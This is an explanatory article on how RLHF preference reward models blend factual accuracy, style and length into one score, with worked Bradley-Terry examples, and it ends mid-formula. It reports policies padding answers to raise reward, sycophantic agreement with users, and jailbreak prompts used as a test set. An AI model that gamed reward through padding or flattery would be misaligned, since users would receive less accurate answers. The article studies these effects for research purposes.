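# How preference reward models mix factual accuracy, style and length in one score

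## What a preference reward model is, and what it means for its score to be mixed

A preference reward model is a language model that reads a question and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would like the answer. Developers build these models because nobody can write a formula for a good reply to an open-ended request, but almost anyone can say which of two replies is better. They collect many of these choices, fit a reward model to them, and then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

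People who choose between answers respond to an answer's accuracy, layout and length, and to how confident it sounds. All of these can affect the score. A high score may then mean that an answer is correct, that it is long and well presented, or some of each.

### From two answers to one number

Suppose someone asks a chatbot who wrote *Frankenstein* and it gives two answers. Answer A names Mary Shelley in 20 words. Answer B names her husband, Percy Shelley, in 520 words with headings and bullet points. An annotator, often a paid worker, reads both and picks one. The result is a pairwise comparison, which records the question, the two answers and which one the annotator preferred. It does not include the reason for the choice.

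An early OpenAI project shows the rest of the pipeline. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Their annotators compared pairs of summaries, 64,832 of which the team later released, and judged how faithfully each conveyed the post to a reader who could not see it. Even with detailed instructions, people disagreed. On a subset of the comparisons, the annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Today the labels often come from language models instead. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists human annotators and carefully prompted language models, alone or together, as the usual sources.

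The reward model begins as an ordinary language model. At each token (a word or a piece of one), a language model computes a long list of numbers, which its last layer uses to predict the next token. Developers replace that layer with a linear layer that has a single output, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. They use only the sum at the final token of the answer as the score, because by then the model has processed everything before it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, gives a range of reward model sizes from about 350 million parameters to 70 billion.

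To get from comparisons to scores, developers use a statistical rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a question $x$ and two answers $y_A$ and $y_B$, the Bradley-Terry model sets

$$P(y_A \text{ preferred to } y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A leads by one point the probability that people prefer A is 73%, and if it leads by two points, 88%.

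Training then looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model, $y_w$ for the answer the annotator preferred (the winner), $y_l$ for the other (the loser), $D$ for the collection of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over that collection. If the annotator chose A but the half-trained model scores B half a point higher, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 38%, and the loss on this pair is 0.97. Once A leads by two points, the loss drops to 0.13. Each pair changes the parameters in proportion to one minus the probability the model gives the recorded choice, so a pair the model already ranks correctly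 by a wide margin barely changes them.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that this amounts to logistic regression on score differences. Because only the differences affect the predicted probabilities, adding ten points to the score of every answer to the *Frankenstein* question changes none of them. A score of 3.6 therefore means nothing by itself, and the loss does not determine how scores for one question compare with scores for another. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

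### What developers do with the number

In reinforcement learning the chatbot, which in this role has the name *policy*, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to itself this process can go wrong, because the reward model has seen only a limited range of answers and its scores outside that range may be worthless. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and trained the policy on

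$$R(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy now gives to answer $y$, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start costs $2.3\beta$ points. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, hence the common name "KL penalty".

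The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. When the team varied $\beta$ with an earlier version of their reward model, annotators judged that light optimisation improved the summaries. Heavier optimisation made them worse while the predicted preference kept rising, until higher scores went with lower human preference. But the penalty limits only how far the policy moves, not the direction. If adding words raises the score more easily than taking more care with the facts, the penalty will not stop the policy from adding words first.

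Best-of-N selection uses the same score without training the policy. The developer draws N answers from a model, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the two *Frankenstein* answers are the draw, the user receives whichever the reward model scores higher. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, classes this as use at inference, when a finished model answers questions. It also describes a hybrid in which developers collect high-scoring answers and fine-tune the model on them.

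### Entanglement

A note in RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes human preferences as "multidimensional, squashed into one number". Every reward model of this type reduces preferences to one number, but simple arithmetic shows that such a model need not mix accuracy with length.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the ideal case as a score that approximates a weighted sum of the qualities of an answer. Imagine a reward model that works exactly like this. It gives 3 points for naming the right author, 1 point for headings and bullets, and half a point for every hundred words. Imagine a second one that is identical except that its weight on length is zero. (The weights are invented.)

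| | Accuracy | Layout | Length | Score, length counted | Score, length ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A: Mary Shelley, 20 words | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Answer B: Percy Shelley, 520 words | 0 | 1 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 1 |

Both models return one number. The model that counts length scores the wrong answer half a point higher than the right one, while the model that ignores length scores the right answer two points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the half-point lead predicts that 62% of people would prefer the wrong answer. We therefore can't tell what affects a score just from the fact that it is a single number, and a score could in principle ignore length.

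Entanglement means that one score depends on accuracy, style and length together, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another and the score does not show which has changed. *Accuracy* means whether what the answer says is true or its result correct. *Style* covers layout, tone, confidence and wording, all of which can change while the facts stated stay the same. The model that counts length fully fits the definition, since 600 extra words raise its score as much as naming the right author. If someone cuts answer B to 420 words, its score falls to 3.1, the same as answer A's, even though A is correct and B is a well-presented mistake. The model that ignores length is still entangled to a lesser degree because it trades accuracy against layout, though at these weights headings can never make up for the wrong name.

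Real reward models contain no such list of weights. The score comes out of a network with millions or billions of parameters, and the value of an extra hundred words may differ from one question to the next. A model with a mixed score can still detect factual errors. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in reference summaries, their larger reward model scored the original above the altered version 97.2% of the time. They also had annotators make small edits that improved a summary. The model scored the improved version higher in 82.8% of cases, close to the 84.1% at which a separate group of people preferred it. Where the edit made the summary shorter, however, the model's figure fell to 62.6% and the people's to 76.4%. The model was therefore sensitive to who did what but also biased towards longer text, although some of the drop was already present in human judgement.

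### Length that carries information and length that does not

Dependence on length is not always a fault. In *A Long Way to Go*, a study of length's role in RLHF, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) grant that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise, since a longer answer may be more informative. A 60-word answer to the *Frankenstein* question could use its extra 40 words to add that the novel came out anonymously in 1818 with a preface by Percy Shelley, which would help a reader who had wondered about Percy. If it used those words to restate the question and praise the novel's lasting fame, that reader would learn nothing from them.

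Length in the restating answer would be a *spurious feature*, a property that predicts the preferred answer in the data but does not itself make an answer better. Whether length is spurious depends on what the words contain and what the question requires. In the Reddit work, choosing the right length was part of the task, because a summary has to balance brevity against coverage of the post. Stiennon and colleagues therefore called length a confounding factor. When they controlled for it, the share of comparisons in which people preferred their model's summaries to the human-written ones fell by about 5 points, to about 65%, so most of the advantage had some other source. When they applied the same models to news articles, the summaries were about half as long as those from models trained on news, and the ratings suggested that longer ones would have done better still. A reward model that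 gave the same bonus for every extra word would be unlikely to score both tasks correctly.

Much the same holds for style. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert objects to dismissing RLHF as "just style transfer", because style has real value to readers and is bound up with the information it presents. His own example shows how hard it is to separate the two. He asks two versions of the same open model, before and after tuning on preferences, what RLHF is. The earlier version replies in four paragraphs of prose. The later one gives similar information at greater length, in numbered points with bold headings. A student revising for an exam might well prefer the list. But Lambert also observes that longer answers can *feel* more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly, and answer B could give that impression too.

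A controlled comparison therefore has to test whether the score rises when the words added to a response tell the reader nothing the question called for, not just whether it rises with length.

### Who uses such models now

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code can often do without a preference model, because a program can check the result. Developers still use preference scores where no such check exists. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how developers at the Chinese company Alibaba trained a family of models with three kinds of reward. They used rules where rules could decide, a language model to grade answers against a reference where one was available, and a reward model trained on human preference data to give a single score for other requests. They credit the last method with making the model more engaging and helpful. Both a pleasing style and factual accuracy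 can make a response more engaging and helpful.

Some developers have already tried to limit this mixing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a scalar reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 comparisons that the developers made by prompting their earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. They kept the preferred and rejected answers at comparable lengths across the dataset to reduce length bias. *GLM-5* (2026) treats correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality as separate objectives, and combines rules, trained reward models and language models that write out evaluations.

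The American laboratories' methods are harder to establish. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning among the model's training text. This confirms that comparisons are still used to train a frontier model, but not that a separate scalar reward model was trained on them, since developers can use preference data in other ways. For example, direct preference optimisation, which Wu describes, trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, without an explicit reward model.

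Researchers still train policies against scalar scores and still encounter the length problem. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), policies trained with a reward model gave longer answers to open-ended requests when the training prompts were more open-ended, and the researchers had to check separately how much of the measured improvement was due to length.

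## How one score comes to mix accuracy, style and length

A score can depend on length and layout for several reasons. Annotators may be willing to accept a factual error in exchange for a fuller answer. They may care only about accuracy, but the reward model measures it badly and uses length as a proxy. Correct answers in the training data may nearly always be longer, so the recorded choices fit a preference for either accuracy or length. Or annotators may disagree, and training merges their different preferences into one set. These causes can operate together, but more data or a larger model affects each differently, so it matters which is present. The worked examples below use invented numbers, and the arithmetic is original unless attributed to a named source.

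### Annotators make the trade themselves

In the earlier *Frankenstein* table the weights belonged to an imaginary reward model. Suppose now that the annotators themselves have weights: 2.0 for the right name, 0.5 for formatting and 0.4 for every hundred words. Their values for answer A (right name, 20 words) and answer B (wrong name, 520 words, formatted) are

$$u(A) = 2.0 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 2.08, \qquad u(B) = 0.5 + 0.4 \times 5.2 = 2.58$$

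and if they choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, they prefer the wrong answer with probability $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$. The 500 extra words are worth exactly 2.0 points to them, which cancels the wrong name, and the headings then tip the balance.

Training a reward model on these choices will reproduce the annotators' trade-off, because any other score fits the choices worse. A reward model that gives 2.0 points for the right name and nothing for anything else predicts that 88% of annotators will choose A. Only 38% do, so its average loss on this pair is 1.37. A reward model with the annotators' weights has an average loss of 0.66, the lowest any model can reach on the pair. Gradient descent therefore moves the first model towards the second.

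A developer could estimate the annotators' weights from their choices on suitable pairs. Among pairs that differ only in whether the name is right, 88% of choices would go to the correct answer, so the weight on a correct name would be the logarithm of the odds, $\log(0.88/0.12) \approx 2.0$. Pairs that differ only in formatting would split 62 to 38, and pairs that differ only by a hundred words would split 60 to 40. A larger reward model or a million more comparisons would reproduce the annotators' trade-off more precisely, because it comes from their choices and not from a statistical error. Only different choices, from different people or under different instructions, would remove it. Real annotators seem to make this kind of trade-off to some extent. In the Reddit summaries, people picked the improved version less often when the improvement had made it shorter.

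### The reward model measures accuracy poorly

Length can also affect the score even when annotators give it no weight. A reward model can easily measure an answer's length, but it can recognize that Percy Shelley is the wrong name only if it has stored the right one. It won't have stored every fact, so its estimate of accuracy will contain errors. If longer answers are correct somewhat more often, length provides information about accuracy that the estimate misses, and a model trained to predict annotators' choices will use it.

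A small regression gives the size of the effect. Let $a$ be an answer's accuracy and $\ell$ its length, both standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $r$ among answers to the same question. Annotators value an answer at $w a$, so they give length no weight of its own. The reward model has only a noisy measure of accuracy, $m = a + e$, where the error $e$ is unrelated to $a$ and $\ell$. The measure's reliability $q$ is the share of its variance that comes from differences in accuracy, so $m$ has variance $1/q$.

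Now fit the score $b_m m + b_\ell \ell$ to the annotators' value $w a$ by least squares. At the best fit, the score has the same covariance with each input as the target has, which gives two equations:

$$\frac{b_m}{q} + r\, b_\ell = w, \qquad r\, b_m + b_\ell = w r$$

From the second, $b_\ell = r(w - b_m)$. Substituting this into the first yields

$$b_m = \frac{w q (1 - r^2)}{1 - q r^2}, \qquad b_\ell = \frac{w r (1 - q)}{1 - q r^2}$$

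With $w = 2$, $r = 0.3$ and $q = 0.5$, length gets a weight of 0.31, and the reading of accuracy gets 0.95 instead of 2. About three standard deviations of extra length then offset a drop of one standard deviation in accuracy. If a standard deviation of length is 150 words, that is about 450 words of padding, even though the annotators never rewarded length.

| Reliability of the reading | Weight on the reading of accuracy | Weight on length |
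|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.57 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

(All rows use $w = 2$ and $r = 0.3$.)

Length gets no weight if the model's reading of accuracy is perfect or if length and accuracy are uncorrelated. A negative correlation gives length a negative weight, so a reward model trained on questions where wrong answers tend to be longer would mark down long answers, including correct ones. More comparisons help only to the extent that they teach the model to recognise errors better, because the weights don't change unless $q$ does.

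The formula is only approximate for a real reward model, because Bradley-Terry training fits a logistic curve to choices rather than a straight line to values. The part of accuracy that the reading misses then acts as extra randomness in the choices, which shrinks both weights towards zero, by the same factor if all the quantities are normally distributed. In the example, the weights become roughly 0.60 and 0.20, so three standard deviations of length still offset one of accuracy. But accuracy is often binary rather than normally distributed, and a neural network need not add its inputs together. The calculation is therefore a more reliable guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

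Tien, He and colleagues (2022) give some experimental support in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found in a systematic study that irrelevant "distractor" features, noise in the stated preferences and partial observation of the situation could each make the learned reward worse. Partial observation is the closest counterpart to a poor reading of accuracy. The noise finding goes beyond the regression, where purely random errors in the choices would make the weights less precise but would not shift any weight to length.

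The same arithmetic applies to annotators. Someone who wants only the true answer but doesn't know who wrote *Frankenstein* may reasonably take 520 confident words as a sign of knowledge. Such an annotator also has a low $q$, so their choices already include a bonus for length. Even a reward model with perfect knowledge of English literature would learn that bonus, because it is trained to predict the annotator's choices. We can't distinguish this case from a real preference for long answers using the recorded choices alone, but the remedy is different, because an annotator who can look up the author may stop rewarding length.

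### Accuracy and length vary together in the data

Recorded choices often contain too little information to determine the weights, unlike in the cases so far. Distinguishing two kinds of ambiguity in what comparisons identify helps explain why.

One of them is harmless. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates a result of Skalse and co-workers for the ideal case, in which the choice probabilities are known for every possible pair. These probabilities determine the total reward of each sequence of events up to an additive constant. For a chatbot the corresponding freedom is a shift that depends only on the question, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out. Adding ten points to every *Frankenstein* answer, which leaves the predicted choices as they were, changes nothing in training either. The best policy under a KL penalty gives each answer a probability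 proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

so the ten points multiply every answer's share by the same factor, which cancels. And since the correct short answer and the wrong long one receive the same ten points, a shift of this kind cannot turn a reward for accuracy into a reward for length.

The harmful ambiguity arises because no dataset covers every pair of answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) illustrates this in a simplified setting, where each attribute of an answer is present or absent and the reward depends on individual attributes and on pairs of attributes. Fitting a reward model then amounts to fitting a linear model to the differences in attributes between the two answers. If both answers agree on an attribute, its difference is zero and the pair gives no information about its weight. If two attributes always differ together, the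 data give information only about the sum of their weights.

Suppose the correct answer in every recorded pair is also 100 words longer, and annotators choose it 88% of the time. To match that rate, a reward model must score the correct answer 2.0 points higher. All three reward models in the next table do this and have identical losses on every pair, but they give different score gaps on a new pair in which the shorter answer is correct.

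| Points for accuracy | Points per 100 words | Prediction for recorded pairs: correct and longer answer wins | Prediction for a new pair: correct but shorter answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

Ten thousand more pairs like those already recorded would determine the sum of the two weights very precisely, but not how that sum is split between them. Testing on held-out pairs from the same source wouldn't expose the problem either. In *Loose lips sink ships*, a paper on length bias, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) warn that a reward model that has learned such a shortcut can do almost perfectly on a held-out test set and still fail on answers from elsewhere.

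A few pairs that set a short correct answer against a long wrong one help far more. If a developer has 100 such pairs among 10,000 comparisons, they can estimate the difference between the accuracy and length weights from those 100 and the sum from the other 9,900. When annotators choose the correct answer 88% of the time in both groups, the standard error on each weight is about 0.15 points, enough to rule out the two lower rows of the table. In less extreme datasets, the correlation is high but not perfect, which makes the estimates less precise. A correlation of 0.9 between the differences in accuracy and in length multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by about 5 compared with uncorrelated differences, and a correlation of 0.99 multiplies it by about 50. More data of the same kind does help in these cases, but only a little per added comparison.

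When the choices don't determine the split, another part of the training procedure does. A penalty on the sum of squared weights, often used to reduce overfitting, would favour the middle row, because 1 and 1 have a smaller sum of squares than 2 and 0. In a neural network, the split depends on which property is easier to extract from the text. Shen and colleagues suspect that length is easier. When they scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model trained on public data about helpfulness and harmlessness, longer answers strongly tended to get higher scores. They treat length as a confounding factor, which may be linked to quality through a common cause or through annotators who favour longer text. Their plot doesn't show which explanation is correct, and it would look much the same if annotators simply liked long answers.

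Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, are optimistic that better analysis can make up for missing pairs. They assume that two kinds of hidden variables, spurious and non-spurious, generate the observed text, and they prove that the non-spurious ones can be recovered from data even without a measured proxy for the spurious ones. Lamparth and colleagues argue that finding the causes behind a preference would require assumptions that preference data cannot supply. The two positions are compatible because Ng and colleagues supply the assumptions themselves, through their model of how the text is generated. A developer who relies on their guarantee has to accept that model, which the comparisons alone will not confirm.

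*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) traces a reward model's reliance on spurious features to how far preferred answers lean towards the spurious feature on average, and to the correlation between that feature and the properties that matter. The first can arise when annotators favour length, and the second is the problem in the table above. The paper also found that training on ties suppresses the reliance overall. The table suggests why: if two equally correct answers differ by a hundred words and are labelled a tie, only the row with no points for length fits the label.

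### Annotators differ from one another

Every calculation so far has treated the annotators as one person with one set of weights. Real datasets pool the choices of many people, and the reward model's input does not include who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they were following.

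They write the value of an alternative $a$ as $u(a, z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context. The probability that $a$ beats $b$ in the pooled data, $p(a, b)$, is then the share of contexts in which $u(a, z)$ exceeds $u(b, z)$, with ties counting as half. Their main theorem concerns the scores that Bradley-Terry training produces from such data. The scores rank alternatives by their Borda count,

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

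where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of alternatives. In words, this is the average probability that $a$ beats another alternative. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate earns points for every rival placed below it.

An example with three answers to one question shows how this can affect how a reward model scores length. One answer is short and correct, one is long and correct, and one is long and wrong. Suppose 60% of annotators want brevity above all and rank the answers in that order. The other 40% want length above all, so they rank the long correct answer first, the long wrong one second and the short correct one last.

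| | Beats short-correct | Beats long-correct | Beats long-wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-correct | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long-correct | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long-wrong | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Long-correct comes first, although 60% of annotators prefer short-correct to it. It gains from its unanimous victory over the wrong answer, while short-correct loses to both rivals among the minority. (The average here leaves out the comparison of an answer with itself, which adds the same amount to every total and does not affect the order.)

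Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these percentages, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, gives scores of 0.31 for long-correct, 0 for short-correct and −1.24 for long-wrong. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer the long correct answer to the short one, but only 40% do. No set of three scores can match all three percentages, so the fit spreads the error across them. Without the long wrong answer in the data, the order reverses, and short-correct leads long-correct by 0.41 points, the natural logarithm of 60/40. Whether this reward model favours length therefore depends partly on which other answers the developers included.

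Real training meets the theorem's conditions only loosely. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set, and a score that can take any value for each alternative, with a small penalty on large scores. In practice, developers may compare only two answers to a question, and the network must apply what it learns from one question to others. The learned scores are therefore unlikely to match Borda counts exactly. Even so, a pooled score is a compromise between people, and it may disagree with the majority on any particular pair.

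The score also may not match the average strength of people's preferences, because a choice records only which answer someone preferred and not by how much. Suppose 80% of annotators miss an error in a long answer and prefer it to a short correct one by 1 point. The other 20% spot the error and consider the long answer worse by 10 points. On average the long answer is worse by 1.2 points, yet it wins 80% of the comparisons, and its Bradley-Terry score is 1.39 points higher. This could easily happen with a factual error that only experts notice.

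Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can reliably recover the order of average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also show that the ordinary procedure generally does recover it when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each alternative independently. Disagreement over length doesn't meet these conditions, because one group values all long answers more and another values them all less.

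A test of the theory used artificial data in which each alternative was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's value was the number itself. From 0.8 up, it was either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip. The average value rises smoothly through 0.8, but the Borda count falls there from about 0.9 to 0.45, because half the time the alternative loses to everything below the threshold. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

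A second experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which half the labels record the more helpful and honest answer and the other half the more harmless one. The team trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7% and the combined model for 25.1%. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the three models ranked 72.6%, 49.5% and 68.2% of pairs correctly, respectively. The combined model kept most of the helpfulness model's skill at judging helpfulness but gained only part of the harmlessness model's resistance to jailbreaks. Although this experiment mixed helpfulness and harmlessness, the situation is the same when some annotators reward correct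 answers, others reward readable ones, and nobody records which was which.

One proposed remedy is to have the reward model return a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single value, so that a wide spread signals disagreement. These distributions can be used to calculate the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. In one version of the method, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined. A low share indicates that the labels mix several standards, but it does not identify those standards.

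Pooling also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the 60% who like brevity claim to prefer the long wrong answer to the long correct one. The short correct answer still averages 60%, but the long correct answer falls to 40% and the long wrong one rises to 50%. The short correct answer, their favourite, now ranks first, but their false reports have distorted the data about accuracy. Anonymous paid annotators have little motive to do this, but users who rate a chatbot they depend on might.

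### Can one number suffice in principle?

These problems all concern scores learned from comparisons, but there is an older dispute about whether a single number could represent what developers want, even if they knew exactly what that was.

The case for using a single score goes back to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward could also account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They answered the worry about multiple goals by saying that a scalar "can represent weighted combinations of objectives" (quoted in Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, *Scalar reward is not enough*, 2021). They regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, and prefer to solve the general problem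 of maximising one cumulative reward.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that the relation runs the other way, because a single reward is a list of rewards with only one entry. They accept that objectives can be added up with weights, but object that some reasonable aims, such as a strict order of priority, are not weighted sums. They also argue that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas an agent that has received only the total lacks the information to do so. In the *Frankenstein* example, someone who has only the scores 2.08 and 2.58 cannot work out the new scores if they decide that length should no longer count.

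*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) later made the disagreement more exact by listing the conditions that preferences must satisfy for a scalar reward to represent them. Four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and a fifth governs how rewards add up over time. When a chatbot gives one answer and receives one score, the classical four are enough. The preferences must rank any two options (completeness). If they rank A above B and B above C, they must rank A above C (transitivity). If they rank A above B, A must stay above B when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third option (independence). And if they rank A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity).

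Requiring a minimum accuracy can break these axioms. Suppose a developer wants the chatbot that users like most, provided that at least 90% of its answers are correct. Chatbot P is correct 90% of the time and users rate it 5. Chatbot Q is correct 80% of the time and users rate it 8. The developer chooses P because Q fails the requirement. Now suppose half of all questions go to a third chatbot that is always correct and rated 5. The mixture with P is correct 95% of the time and averages 5, while the mixture with Q is correct 90% of the time and averages 6.5. Both meet the requirement, so the developer now chooses the mixture with Q. Adding the same chatbot to both options has reversed the choice. This violates independence, so no scalar reward can represent these preferences. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can violate both independence and continuity.

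Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that if a single reward of the standard kind can rank all policies as a goal combining several rewards does, then a weighted sum of those rewards can too. Apart from degenerate cases, no single reward can therefore reproduce the rankings given by strict priorities, minimum thresholds or judging a policy by its worst score. They acknowledge that this result applies only when the reward must reproduce the whole ranking. Some scalar reward will always make a particular policy come out best if that policy is deterministic and does not change over time. But training rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others also matters.

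For ranking individual answers, the limitation is milder than it sounds, because a single score can still give accuracy strict priority. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points, every answer loses one point per thousand words, and answers are capped at a thousand words. Every correct answer then beats every wrong one, and length decides only between answers that are equally correct. The priority fails only when scores are averaged over many answers. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time in 100 words scores 8.9, and one that is right 90.1% of the time in 900 words scores 8.11. A strict priority for accuracy would favour the second chatbot, but few developers would regret choosing the first.

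Vamplew and colleagues are right that one number cannot express every goal, but a developer who wants true answers first and short ones second can approximate that priority with suitable weights. Those weights are hard to learn from human choices between answers. Scoring each quality separately would not by itself solve this problem, because an accuracy score learned from the same choices can still be higher for longer answers that are no more accurate.

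## Checking the comparison data: what annotators reward

A reward model learns how to trade off accuracy, style and length from annotators' recorded choices, so a developer can check whether those choices mix the three qualities before training anything. The easiest check is to count words, and the one that takes the most work is to look up facts. Only the fact check compares the choices with the truth.

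### How often the longer answer wins

Counting how often annotators chose the longer of two answers shows whether length and choice are related. If they are unrelated, annotators will have chosen the longer answer about half the time. With 10,000 comparisons the standard error is half a percentage point, so even a small imbalance will show.

Singhal and colleagues applied this rule to three public datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, with human labels. Stack contains answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange forums, and the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. RLCD contains pairs of dialogue replies written by a language model. Nobody judged these replies; the rejected one is the reply for which the model's instructions could include a line asking for unhelpful output. The team also trained a reward model with seven billion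 parameters on each dataset, so the rule can be compared with a trained model.

| Dataset | Source of the choice | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Pairs the reward model ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Stack | Upvotes | 59.6% | 70% |
| RLCD | Instructions to the writing model | 63.1% | 80% |

On WebGPT, the rule beats chance by 5.7 points, about half the reward model's margin of 11.5. On the other two datasets, its margin is slightly less than half the reward model's. The largest imbalance is in RLCD, where no annotator could have favoured length, so it must come from the way the replies were produced. This is a reason to run the check on synthetic comparisons as well as human ones.

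A figure such as 55.7% averages over pairs that affect training very differently. Singhal and colleagues followed each training pair over several passes through the data and recorded how far the reward model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero. When the model scored the preferred answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer of the two, and when it scored the preferred answer much lower, that answer was usually the shorter. A mild imbalance in the whole dataset can therefore be a strong one among the pairs the model learns easily.

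The check can also overstate or understate length bias. If annotators always choose the correct answer, and the correct answer is longer in 60% of pairs, the rule scores 60% even though length didn't affect any choice. Now suppose the correct answer is shorter in 60% of pairs, and annotators wrongly choose the longer answer in one sixth of those pairs but make no other mistakes. The longer answer then wins 40% of all pairs because it is correct and another 10% because it is long, so the rule scores exactly 50% and doesn't reveal the bias.

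### Regressing the choices on named features

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured several properties of each pair and estimated their weights together, using 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They were studying sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, authoritativeness, concision and agreement with the user's stated beliefs, with ties allowed. They then used logistic regression to predict the human choice from these comparisons.

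The regression matched the human choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (roughly 72%). So a short list of readable features accounts for most of what the larger model could predict. No single feature moved the probability of winning by more than about 6 points, but small effects add up. If an answer leads on five features that would each raise its chance of winning from 50% to 56%, the regression predicts that it wins 77% of the time. All else equal, answers did better when they were truthful and when they matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs stayed among the most predictive features when the team dropped parts of the data or hid other features, but authoritativeness overtook it in some of these reruns.

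Two things limit what we can conclude about accuracy. The list has no word count, so features such as "rigorous" and "informative" may capture part of the effect of length. Also, GPT-4 judged which responses were "truthful" without a reference answer to check against. If its mistakes are random, the earlier arithmetic on noisy readings applies, so truthfulness gets too little weight and whatever tends to accompany it gets too much. If confident wording biases GPT-4's judgments as it does annotators', the two will agree because of the wording rather than the accuracy, and truthfulness will get too much weight.

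Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, offers a different kind of regression. The site ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model in which each chatbot has one strength. In August 2024 its operators added differences in style to the formula, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z\big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}$$

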